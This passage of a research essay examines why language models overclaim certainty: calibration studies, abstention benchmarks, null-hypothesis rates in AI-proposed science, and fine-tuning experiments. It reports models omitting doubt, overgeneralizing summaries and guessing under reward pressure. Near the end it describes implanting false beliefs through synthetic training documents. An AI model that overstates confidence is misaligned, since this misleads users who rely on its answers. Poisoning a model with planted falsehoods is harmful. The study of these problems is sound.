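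Some of this preference may be reasonable. In the tests of chat models, 32% of hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of strengthened ones. Raters who only wanted correct answers would therefore reject hedged texts more often, and the data don't separate that motive from a dislike of hedging. Either way, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to penalize the hedge itself. Raters, like Reddit voters, choose among existing replies, and their choices could make an assistant sound too sure even if its corpus included all of people's doubts.

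### More confidence in its own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found an effect that at first resembles a trace of selective authorship. They showed post-trained models a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either in the assistant's own earlier message or in the user's message. They tried all four options for every question, so three of the four answers shown as the model's own were wrong.

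Models gave higher confidence to an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. The average difference on MMLU was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. For GPT-5.2, the one commercial model in the study, it was 8 to 22 points. Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The total averaged 135% to 243% across the three measures when the user supplied the answers, and 198% to 315% when they appeared as the model's own.

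The result is contrary to what we would expect from *sycophancy*, models' tendency to agree with users. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues explain it as a kind of self-consistency, in which a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct.

A model could learn such a rule from ordinary text. In the earlier example with a thousand readers, those who wrote an answer were right 91% of the time, compared with 75% for readers in general, so writing an answer was a sign of knowing it. People who volunteer an answer also usually say they are quite sure of it when asked, while someone who shows an answer and asks whether it is right probably has doubts. A model that learned these patterns and applied them to its own messages would behave roughly as the experiment found. It would be making the mistake in Ortega and colleagues' two-box example, where a model treats its own choice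 as evidence of knowledge that only the expert had.

Post-training is an equally good explanation. The assistant's messages in demonstrations are mostly correct because developers want them to be, so a model can learn that anything in the assistant's message is probably true. The wording of some prompts also differed between versions, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

Testing base models could help decide between these explanations. Researchers could compare a plain-text dialogue in which a speaker gives an answer and then states how sure they are with one in which the speaker rates somebody else's answer. If confidence differed between the two dialogues in base models, that would point to the pretraining text. A gap that appeared only after training on demonstrations would point to the demonstrations. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the effect of ownership only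 in post-trained models.

Stated confidence also seems to involve more than a learned way of speaking. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, a post-trained Google model, as it rated its confidence in its answers to trivia questions. They found a confidence signal at the line break just after the answer, before the model states its rating. When they copied this activity from a low-rated answer into a high-rated one, the second rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The signal also predicted stated confidence better than token probabilities alone.

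This counts against the idea that a model merely repeats the confidence of the people it imitates. It is compatible with the weaker idea that the model evaluates its answer internally but has learned from text how firmly to express the result. In Kumaran and colleagues' setup, the ratings were fairly well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.12. The same model did far worse on MMLU, where most of the answers it rated were wrong.

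### What base models do when they don't know

All the results on token probabilities are consistent with the selective authorship hypothesis, which predicts good calibration in base models even when their training text expresses little doubt. A shortage of written doubt should mainly affect how often a model says it is unsure or declines to answer. Huang and colleagues could hardly have detected this effect, because they told the models to reply with only a name and gave the base models two examples in which someone knew the answer.

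Base models' stated confidence does fit the defence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the six base models to give their confidence in each MMLU option as a percentage. The average ECE was 0.39, compared with 0.10 or less for the same models when the researchers read their confidence from token probabilities. Much of this must be overconfidence, because only a quarter of the options were right and a model that always said 0% would have an ECE of 0.25. Post-training with the chat format then raised the average to 0.61.

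Base models therefore overstated their confidence before any training on preferences or rewards. Selective authorship is one possible reason, but a simpler one is that people seldom attach a percentage to their own answers. A base model so has few examples to learn from, and many of the percentages in its corpus measure something else. A model that picks a common number regardless of the question would also have a high ECE. When the researchers instead asked whether each answer was true and used the probability the model assigned to "true", the base models' ECE averaged 0.10.

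Abstention is a more direct test. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, gathered more than 35,000 questions that a model should decline to answer or should answer with a caveat. Some have no known answer or rest on a false premise. Others leave out essential information, such as a dog's weight when asking how much medicine to give it. The main measure is *recall*, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. *AbstentionBench* compares the LLaMA 3.1 base model with the three versions of Tülu 3, the series in which near-certain errors rose at every stage.

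Training on demonstrations and preferences increased abstention for most kinds of question. But abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply after training on demonstrations, possibly because the demonstrations included few such questions. Training with verifiable rewards then reduced abstention. The results were similar for a 70-billion-parameter model.

For most kinds of question, the base model abstained less than the versions trained on demonstrations and preferences. This is the best evidence so far that something is missing before post-training begins. Preference training made Tülu 3 more prone to make errors with near certainty, but also more willing to decline most kinds of unanswerable question, so token-level confidence and abstention can rise together.

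Evidence from the last stage of post-training supports the rival explanation, that scoring rewards guessing. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that abstention fell by 24% on average in two models after other developers trained them further to reason step by step. The models often expressed uncertainty in their reasoning but not in their final answers.

These results are limited as evidence about the corpus. A base model may fail to abstain because it continues the prompt with more questions instead of answering it. Many of the test questions are also unanswerable for everyone. Recognizing a false premise is different from recognizing one's own ignorance, which the boiler thread's 950 silent readers would have expressed. Another language model classified responses as abstentions or not, and it agreed with human annotators 88% of the time.

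The wording of a test can also change how often models abstain. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) compared reasoning problems with and without "Unknown" among the options. On problems that had an answer, adding the option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points, although the models' written reasoning supported the right answer almost as often as before. In OLMo 3 7B, the log-probability of "Unknown" rose by 5.4 in the base model and 11.7 after training on demonstrations, but by only 0.6 in a version trained with reinforcement learning.

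The base model could thus produce "Unknown" when the prompt suggested it, which makes a low rate of abstention on open questions harder to interpret. Forum threads don't list "Unknown" as a possible answer, so a model trained on them may need a prompt that does before it will give that answer.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the cause inside ten post-trained models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. They took the score a model gave to the most likely first token of an answer, $z_{\text{answer}}$, and the score it gave to the most likely first token of a phrase such as "I don't know", $z_{\text{abstain}}$. The difference measures which way the model leans:

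$$\Delta=z_{\text{answer}}-z_{\text{abstain}}.$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that a model leans toward answering. The sign of $\Delta$ matched what the model then did 98% of the time. On average, the models leaned toward answering 27% of unanswerable questions (range 11% to 41%). But $\Delta$ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so it partly distinguished the two.

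Nguyen and colleagues then split $\Delta$ into contributions from the models' internal components and found that a small set of them, typically about 5%, had the most influence on whether the models answered or abstained. Components in earlier layers pushed toward answering, while those in later layers pushed toward abstaining, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later-layer components a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unanswerable questions the models answered.

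Pretraining and post-training can both change every layer, so the push toward answering in earlier layers need not come from pretraining, and the correction in later layers need not come from post-training. Repeating the analysis on base models would show whether each is present before post-training.

To test the hypothesis, researchers most need a count of how often a large base model admits ignorance without being prompted to. They could present factual questions as parts of forum threads, interviews and exam transcripts, sample many continuations, and compare the rate of "I don't know" with the rate at which the model's best guess is wrong. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* did something similar with small models and found no significant increase in hedging on unfamiliar questions. Nobody seems to have published such a count for both a large base model and its post-trained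 version.

### How often current models abstain or err

Developers publish little evidence of whether the problem is shrinking. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the technical reports and model cards for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Developers reported results on dozens of ability and safety tests for all nine, but did not report calibration for any of them.

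*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Brianne Lee, July 2026) is a small experiment that compared the stated confidence of several newer models. Lee gave them three short handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked which was written by a 17-year-old boy, which by a 28-year-old woman and which by a 45-year-old man. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence |
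|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 27 points, while DeepSeek V4 was overconfident by 65. The five developers presumably trained on much of the same public text, so a gap in that text can't by itself explain such different results. However, the differences come more from accuracy than from confidence, and three texts on one subject are too few to rank the models. The 17-year-old's answer was the most formal and hedged of the three, which led several models to attribute it to an adult. The task didn't allow abstention, and it provides little evidence about factual questions.

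*Wrong with Confidence*, from November 2026, tested models on factual questions, some of which left out information needed to answer them. Its figures imply that about 44% of the answers models attempted were wrong. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers were assertive, so most of the overclaiming consisted of leaving out doubt rather than adding emphasis. When a question didn't make clear whom or what it was about, the models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. Of those 471 answers, 52% were wrong.

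## Scientific findings as a test case

Science makes a good test case because researchers can estimate independently what its journals leave out. They can use Registered Reports, funders' lists of studies, and public registries, where sponsors list clinical trials before anyone knows the results. Replications, in which researchers repeat published experiments, show how many of the findings are reliable. *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) describes a large replication project with similar success rates in economics, education, business, sociology and political science.

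Researchers can compare a model's predictions with the truth as well as with the literature. A model that took the literature at face value would overestimate how often experiments work and how large their effects are.

### Hypotheses that predict no effect

A scientist can hypothesize that something makes no difference, for example that changing what people see on social media for six months won't alter how they feel about the opposing political party. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, measured how often models propose such hypotheses. They collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted without waiting for a journal) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. A language model extracted each paper's hypotheses and turned its introduction into background facts followed by an open question. After discarding questions that gave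 away the authors' hypotheses, the team had 26 models propose as many hypotheses for each paper as its authors had stated.

The authors predicted the absence of an effect in only 0.8% of papers, and every model did so less often. The figures for some of the models on a sample of 10,000 papers show how much they differed:

| Source of hypotheses | Papers with a null hypothesis, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
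| Authors | 103 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5 |
| o3 | 2 |
| o1 | 1 |

In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had proposed a null hypothesis, none of the models proposed one. The best single model, Ministral 3B, did so in only 1.85% of these cases. On the social media question, GPT-4o predicted that seeing more opposing views would make people warmer toward the other party, while OpenAI's o3 predicted less hostility among weak partisans and more among strong ones. However, the study had no second group of scientists working from the same questions. Such a group might also have missed most of the null hypotheses, since authors so rarely propose them.

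Publication bias alone doesn't explain the gap. The authors' hypotheses come from papers that somebody chose to write, so they already reflect any such selection. A model that simply matched the literature would propose null hypotheses, which are already rare there, about as often as the authors do, not a third as often or less.

One possible explanation is a bias toward likely answers. Suppose a model learns that 1% of hypotheses predict no effect, and post-training or the sampling settings then square the odds. The odds of a null hypothesis would fall from about 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000, which is roughly o1's rate. The imbalance would then come from the literature, and a later step would exaggerate it. Bao and colleagues suggest something similar happens during pretraining, when a model compresses its training text and may lose rare forms of reasoning.

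They also compared three base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training reduced the number of null hypotheses by 71% in Qwen3-4B and by 91% in Ministral-3B, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more of them after post-training. This inconsistency is evidence against post-training being the sole cause, but it still looks like a large cause in two of the three pairs. The DeepSeek models in the table also suggest that post-training has a large effect. DeepSeek built both from the same base model, and R1, which it trained to reason step by step, proposed a quarter as many null hypotheses as V3.

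The prompt may also have contributed by asking for "publishable, novel, and feasible" hypotheses. A model that has learned how journals treat null results might avoid them when a user asks for something publishable. Most of the researchers who told Franco and colleagues why they had abandoned null results said they didn't think the results were publishable.

Bao and colleagues point out that the papers' authors could draw on experience and preliminary results that no model had. They note that researchers often present a hypothesis they thought of after seeing the data as if it had come first. Some of the authors' null "predictions" may therefore be results, which a model could hardly have anticipated. The gap remained when the models received the papers' full introductions, with the hypotheses removed, and when one system could search the web. But the study tested only one round of proposals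 from general-purpose models, and the models in the table are more than a year old.

The models also seldom rejected ideas. Scientists who rated AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers gave weak ones harsh scores, while the models' ratings clustered somewhat above the middle of the nine-point scale. Telling the models to use the extremes increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points. Selective authorship could contribute to this, since most peer reviews stay private and few harsh ones appear in training text. But training on human approval would also make a model less likely to criticize.

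### Effects that come out too large

A model can also expect an effect that exists but get its size wrong. In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples. GPT-4 answered each survey as many imaginary people, who had seen different versions of the material. The difference between the groups' average answers was the predicted effect. These predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

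The version later published in *Nature* covers 469 effects and almost 120,000 participants. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 wasn't just reproducing results from its training data. However, the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology. Correlation can't reveal this error because it ignores scale, so a forecaster who exactly doubled every effect would still have a perfect correlation.

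We would expect inflated predictions from a model that learned from a literature of inflated effects. The 70 experiments are a good standard of comparison because the researchers registered their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to report only the largest effects.

But the simulation itself could have caused the doubling. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by four points among people who read it properly, and has no effect on the half of real participants who skim it. The real average effect is two points. If every simulated participant responds as though they had read the message properly, the predicted effect is four.

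Too little variation among simulated people can also inflate an effect. Researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation of the answers to compare experiments that use different scales. If a message raises the average answer by 5 points and the standard deviation is 25, the standardized effect is 0.2. If simulated people shift by the same 5 points but their answers have a standard deviation of only 12.5, the standardized effect is 0.4. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* (Park, Schoenegger and Zhu, 2024) reports this lack of variation in GPT-3.5.

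The results of *Can AI replace human subjects?* suggest that something besides publication bias contributes to overclaiming. The study used GPT-4 as the participant in 154 psychology experiments from leading journals. GPT-4 reproduced 76.0% of the main effects, but most of its effect sizes were above the original study's 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the original data. Many of the original effect sizes were probably inflated already, because the experiments had gone through the usual selection for significant results. If GPT-4 had only absorbed the effect sizes in the literature, its own would have been about as large as the originals.

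Asking GPT-4 to forecast experimental results directly would help separate the explanations. If its forecasts were the right size but the effects doubled when it played the participants, the error would come from the simulation. If both methods doubled the effects, inflated beliefs would be the more likely explanation.

A test based on published results can also reward a bias toward positive findings. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, asked GPT models to pick out the real conclusions of 276 field experiments in economics. Each question offered the true conclusion, its reverse and a third option, usually that there was no relationship. The models were right 78% of the time. Because "no relationship" was almost always wrong, a model that always rejected that option could have scored about 50% by guessing between the other two, compared with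 the 33% expected from guessing among all three, without any knowledge of economics.

### Summaries that broaden a finding

A model summarizing a paper can turn "the treatment helped these 60 patients" into "the treatment helps patients", even with the original finding in its input. Peters and Chin-Yee studied this in 2025. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) reports their results: models' summaries of scientific work overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases and were nearly five times as likely as summaries by people to broaden a claim.

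The models had the original wording, so a lack of published null results can't be the direct cause. They may have learned to broaden claims from abstracts, which Thelwall found often state a finding more strongly than the paper's discussion does. But people write those abstracts, and the models broadened claims much more often than the human summarizers did. As with null hypotheses, copying human writing doesn't explain the whole difference. Training on raters' preference for plain, unhedged statements could explain some of the rest, since the quickest way to make a summary plainer is to drop its qualifications.

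### The null result gap

Chauhan is concerned with systems that automate research by searching the literature, proposing hypotheses and judging the results. To describe the bias such systems start with, the paper defines a *null result gap*:

$$\Delta=\Pr[\text{presented as positive}\mid\text{published}]-\Pr[\text{true or replicates}\mid\text{published}].$$

Chauhan uses 92% as the share of published psychology hypotheses presented as successful. An earlier project replicated about 36% of 100 studies, which leaves a gap of 0.56. Dolan describes a replication rate of about half for the social sciences, which would make the gap about 0.42. Chauhan roughly estimates the gap at 0.60 for drug discovery and 0.35 for cancer biology.

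The null result gap measures unreliable claims among published results, not how many null results are missing. Suppose scientists test 100 hypotheses, of which 20 are true, and publish only those 20, all as positive results. Every published claim is true, so $\Delta$ is zero even though 80 results are missing. A model trained on this literature could be right about every published finding and still greatly overestimate the chance that a new hypothesis is true. The gap is therefore closer to a measure of author overconfidence than of selective authorship, although selection for significant results increases it.

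Chauhan then argues that an automated system amplifies the bias at three stages. Searching for papers multiplies it by $\alpha_1$, writing by $\alpha_2$ and automated evaluation by $\alpha_3$:

$$A_\Delta=\alpha_1\alpha_2\alpha_3=1.4\times1.3\times1.2\approx2.18.$$

These multipliers are assumptions. Chauhan calls them "first-order estimates, not direct measurements" and leaves measuring them to later research. The definition requires each multiplier to be at least 1, so the formula cannot represent a system that reduces the bias. Even Chauhan's most cautious setting, 1.1 at every stage, gives an amplification of 1.33.

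The evidence cited for the multipliers supports them only loosely. Chauhan bases the search multiplier partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published. But that selection happened before the papers entered the literature, so using it again for the search stage risks counting it twice. The evaluation multiplier draws on evidence that models acting as judges favor longer answers and answers in certain positions. A preference for the first answer favors positive findings only if they tend to come first.

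Researchers could measure the first multiplier by building a collection with a known share of null results and counting how many a search system retrieves. Goyal and colleagues made a similar comparison on Reddit between the comments a search tool used and those it didn't.

Chauhan also warns of a loop in which automated systems publish mostly positive claims and later models train on them. Bao and colleagues found a trend that would fit this in the abstracts of 39 million papers in medicine and social science from 2010 to 2025. The share of abstracts that didn't mention a null result had been falling, but it rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and it rose more in medicine, where research involving AI is more common. AI polishing doesn't seem to explain the rise, because when a model polished 100,000 older abstracts, the rate of null statements didn't change. But Bao and colleagues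 couldn't tell which researchers had used a language model to plan or write their papers. The rise could also have come from larger datasets, which make small effects easier to detect.

### Asking models which trials will succeed

Lee's proposed experiment would directly test whether models overestimate the chance of success. Lee would take 200 to 500 completed trials from the registry ClinicalTrials.gov and give several models only what was known at the start, such as the drug, the disease and the design. Lee expects the models to assign high probabilities of success to trials that failed.

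That result alone wouldn't show optimism. Suppose 60% of trials succeed and a forecaster who knows nothing else gives every trial a 60% chance. The forecasts are calibrated, even though the failed trials also get 60%. Lee would also measure how well the models rank the trials, which doesn't depend on the general level of their forecasts. The most important measure is the average forecast minus the share of trials that succeeded.

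A model might also learn how often drugs fail without training on many reports of individual failures. Lee cites an estimate that more than 90% of drug candidates entering clinical trials never win approval. People report that figure even if they don't write up the trials behind it, much as people writing for toddlers mention that bananas are yellow.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a similar test, but on whether trials finished rather than whether the treatment worked. Four models estimated the chance of completion for 675 late-stage cancer trials, of which 75.4% had finished:

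| Model | Average forecast | Gap from the true rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −9.6 points | 0.096 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −4.0 points | 0.064 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −6.0 points | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −8.1 points | 0.219 |

All four models were slightly too pessimistic on average. But DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was badly overconfident about individual trials, since it gave 85% of them a forecast of 0 or 100. An average can look reasonable when extreme errors in both directions cancel out.

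The result is only weak evidence against Lee's hypothesis. Sponsors stop trials for many reasons, and they cited lack of efficacy for only 15.7% of the stopped cancer trials in Fezzi's full dataset. A trial can also run to the end and show that the drug does nothing. Fezzi also used only trials with posted results, so the test leaves out sponsors who never reported any.

Fezzi's study also shows two problems that Lee's design would have to solve. First, the models had seen many of the trials before. Given only a description of a trial's design, they returned the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of the trials. Second, some registry information that appears to date from the start of a trial comes from its end. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces its planned enrollment with the number of patients who actually joined, so a low figure reveals the outcome. Lee's test should therefore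 use the first version of each registry entry and only trials that ended after the models' training cutoffs. The models ranked a random completed trial above a random stopped one 77% to 92% of the time in the main set, compared with 57% to 72% on 136 trials that ended after GPT-5.5's cutoff.

The models' familiarity with the registry also affects the interpretation. A registry lists trials whether or not they succeed, so models trained on it had access to failures that journals leave out. Clinical trials may therefore be one of the areas where a gap in the journals does the least harm.

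In another recent test, models were too pessimistic about hypotheses themselves. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, gave models biological hypotheses such as "Drug D downregulates gene G in cell line C", along with results from related experiments. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked supported hypotheses above unsupported ones about three-quarters of the time. But the probabilities they gave were too low overall, and their forecasts were not significantly more accurate than assigning 50% to every hypothesis.

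This is the opposite of what a positive tilt would produce, although the test set may explain it. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that half were true. In a typical screen, most drugs don't affect most genes, so a low estimate could be sensible for a randomly chosen drug and gene but too low for this test. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration somewhat. Either way, neither model seems to have assumed that most hypotheses succeed.

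Models hardly ever propose a null hypothesis but doubt the positive ones they read. These behaviors are compatible because proposing a hypothesis is a different task from judging one. Scientists usually propose an effect because it would be interesting if it existed, and they may privately think it unlikely. A model can learn this convention from papers without learning that most proposed effects are real. Bao and colleagues' results may therefore reflect how models write hypotheses more than what they predict experiments will find.

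### Comparing fields with more and less publication bias

Lee also suggests comparing medical specialties. For each one, researchers would measure the share of positive results in journals and the real success rate in registries. Lee argues that if models made larger errors in specialties with more publication bias, that would be evidence that the bias causes the errors.

A model's overestimates of trial success could rise with publication bias even if the model learned nothing from the published literature. Suppose journals in two specialties both print 90% positive results, but 20% of trials succeed in the first and 60% in the second. Publication bias is then 70 percentage points in the first and 30 in the second. A model that gives every trial a 50% chance of success overestimates the success rate by 30 points in the first specialty and underestimates it by 10 in the second. The model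 overestimates more where publication bias is larger because both figures are calculated by subtracting the real success rate.

A better comparison would use fields with similar success rates whose journals differ in how many null results they publish. The social sciences are a possible place to look because Dolan describes similar replication rates there, but those rates cover only published findings. Researchers would need Registered Reports or complete lists of funded studies to estimate how often hypotheses in each field succeed. They could then ask models to predict the results of studies that ended after the models were trained. If the models were more optimistic in fields that publish fewer null results, the missing null results would be a likely cause, since differences in real success rates could not explain the pattern.

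## Experiments that change the training text

Comparisons between fields, languages or finished models always leave rival explanations, because more than the training text differs. An experiment can change the text and hold everything else constant. No published experiment seems to have done this for selective authorship. The closest ones train a model on answers it doesn't already know, or on claims marked as uncertain. Most change the fine-tuning data, because pretraining a model twice costs far more.

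### Training on answers the model doesn't have

In theory, a model overclaims when it learns to write like authors who knew more than it does. Researchers can recreate this knowledge gap by finding questions that a base model can't answer, then fine-tuning it on the right answers, as if a well-informed annotator had written them.

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, did this with Llama 2 7B and questions from TriviaQA. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the base model and called the question unfamiliar if too many of the answers were wrong. Then they fine-tuned the model on three versions of the data, which differed in where "I don't know" replaced the right answer:

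| Questions with "I don't know" as the answer | What the model did as new questions became less familiar |
|---|---|
| None | Gave more wrong answers |
| The unfamiliar ones | Said "I don't know" more often |
| The same number, chosen at random | Said "I don't know" no more often |

Kang and colleagues' explanation is that a model can't learn the right answer to each unfamiliar question easily, but it can quickly learn what such answers tend to look like. It settles on the single distribution of responses that best fits all the unfamiliar training examples, whatever the question:

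$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i).$$

Here $s_i$ is the training answer to question $i$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. When a new question is unfamiliar, the model falls back on this distribution. In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues arranged the training data so that the answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. The model's answers to new unfamiliar questions then shifted toward B and C, even when the right answer was A or D.

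This is strong evidence for the third link, that models learn the habit from text, at least in fine-tuning. Text shaped by selective authorship resembles the data that contained no "I don't know."

The random version matters just as much. It contained as many admissions of ignorance as the successful version, but they didn't match what the model didn't know. If the 950 silent readers of the boiler thread had all replied, their admissions would presumably have matched the model's ignorance better than the random ones but less well than those in the successful version, because questions that stump people often, but not always, stump models too.

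Kang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, giving 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. The models guessed at unfamiliar questions when abstaining also scored −3, and abstained when it scored 0. Under the second rule, answering scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 60%. So either the training text or the reward can make a model guess, and the experiment doesn't show which has more effect in commercial assistants.

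In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Zorik Gekhman and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects a model's existing knowledge. They used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and counted a fact as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in all 170 attempts. They kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied the share of unfamiliar facts.

The model learned these facts slowly. If training stopped when accuracy on separate questions peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unfamiliar facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes they did a lot. A model that saw only unfamiliar facts fell from 37.5% to 25.8% accuracy between those two points. On questions the base model had always answered correctly, it fell from 95.6% to 55.8%. Across all the runs, a simple equation fitted the accuracy well:

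$$\text{accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the familiar and unfamiliar facts that the model had learned so far, each as a share of the training set. Unfamiliar facts also lowered accuracy on kinds of question that were absent from the training set. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had learned to answer without grounds.

They then replaced the answers to the unfamiliar half of one training set with "I don't know". The outcomes for all test questions follow from the accuracy and answer rates they reported:

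| Training answers to unfamiliar questions | Passes | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 5–10 | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| The true answer | 50 | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 5–10 | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| "I don't know" | 50 | 34% | 21% | 44% |

With the shorter training, the model lost about one right answer for every five wrong ones it avoided. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

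### Learned guessing or lost facts

The drop in accuracy may have another cause. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, using equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar facts. Accuracy on familiar facts outside the training set first rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned the unfamiliar ones. When the training set contained only familiar facts, accuracy stayed high.

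Kaplan and colleagues taught a model invented facts about two kinds of place. Some had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb42". Learning facts about the places with realistic names made the model forget facts about real cities, and the forgetting increased quickly with the number of new facts. Learning a million facts about the places with codes caused almost no forgetting. If the model had learned a habit of guessing, the names shouldn't have mattered much. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts mainly overwrite old ones with similar internal representations.

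The test doesn't rule out that a model learned to guess only when a question contains a strange code. Other evidence favors interference, though. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a finding that after a model learns new facts, the answers from those facts become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. This looks more like new facts interfering with old ones than like a general willingness to guess.

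The accuracy losses in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment are weak evidence about selective authorship because they probably reflect forgetting, which would also happen if the training text were full of doubt about other things. Forgetting can't easily explain Kang and colleagues' result. The model could never answer the questions they tested, and relabeling the unfamiliar examples turned its wrong answers into admissions of ignorance.

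Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, moved closer to the way developers train assistants. They started from 3,468 crowd-written conversations and split each reply into separate claims. For each factual claim, they asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions that the claim would answer, to see whether it could recall the claim consistently. It could for 79.4% of them. They had another model rewrite the replies without the remaining claims, or replace a reply with a refusal if too little was left. Then they asked the fine-tuned models for biographies of 500 people:

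| Fine-tuning data | Refusals | Supported claims in the biographies written |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 4 | 36.0% |
| Replies without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 45.1% |
| Replies without claims the model couldn't recall, some replaced by refusals | 252 | 56.2% |

The biographies the models did write contained about ten supported claims each, whether the models were trained on the original replies or the strictest rewrite. Unsupported claims fell from about 18 per biography with the original replies to about 8 with the strictest rewrite. Part of this fall comes from the model declining to write about obscure people, which left it with easier biographies.

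The middle row suggests that removing claims makes a model more accurate but doesn't teach it to decline, which would require examples of declining. This evidence is weak because the two filters also judged claims differently. If the finding holds, it matters for selective authorship, because a corpus can avoid overloading a model with unfamiliar facts and still contain no examples of people admitting ignorance. Post-training can supply those examples. Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same model refused to write 243 of the 500 biographies.

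### Whether models discount doubtful text

Adding doubts that writers left out of the training text would help only if models learn to treat a qualified claim as less certain. A model trained on "this drug may relieve pain" ten thousand times might learn to write "may" but still treat the claim as if the word weren't there.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model can learn which source to trust. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on two kinds of text. The first was statements of whose alias it was, such as "xyz is Cleopatra", each preceded by one of two random strings. The second was questions and answers about the aliases. Statements preceded by one string always agreed with those answers, and those preceded by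 the other never did.

In a second stage, the model saw statements about new aliases, with no questions or answers. All of these statements were correct, so the strings were the only hint about which to believe. The model later did better on questions about aliases that had appeared with the reliable string. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs. It also appeared in other models, and weakly in a tiny model trained from scratch on a number puzzle.

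On one test, the model learned more from statements with a string it had never seen than from statements with the reliable string, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues couldn't explain why. Even when "is" and "is not" replaced the strings, the model only partly distinguished them. Direct questions about who an alias referred to showed that it had absorbed "is" statements better, but questions about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived, showed no such difference.

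Warnings in ordinary language were less effective. For *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated a false claim as true, for example that bakers normally bake cakes at 450 °F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web pages. For most kinds of claim, the model then used the falsehood in practical tasks and defended it in debate.

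Next, the researchers put a notice at the top of every document that it was synthetic and was meant to make language models believe something false. The notice weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. A longer notice that pointed out the false parts did no better with plausible claims. Yet when the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily recognized from the notice that they weren't. Whether the documents attributed their claims to famous institutions, invented ones or none also made no difference.

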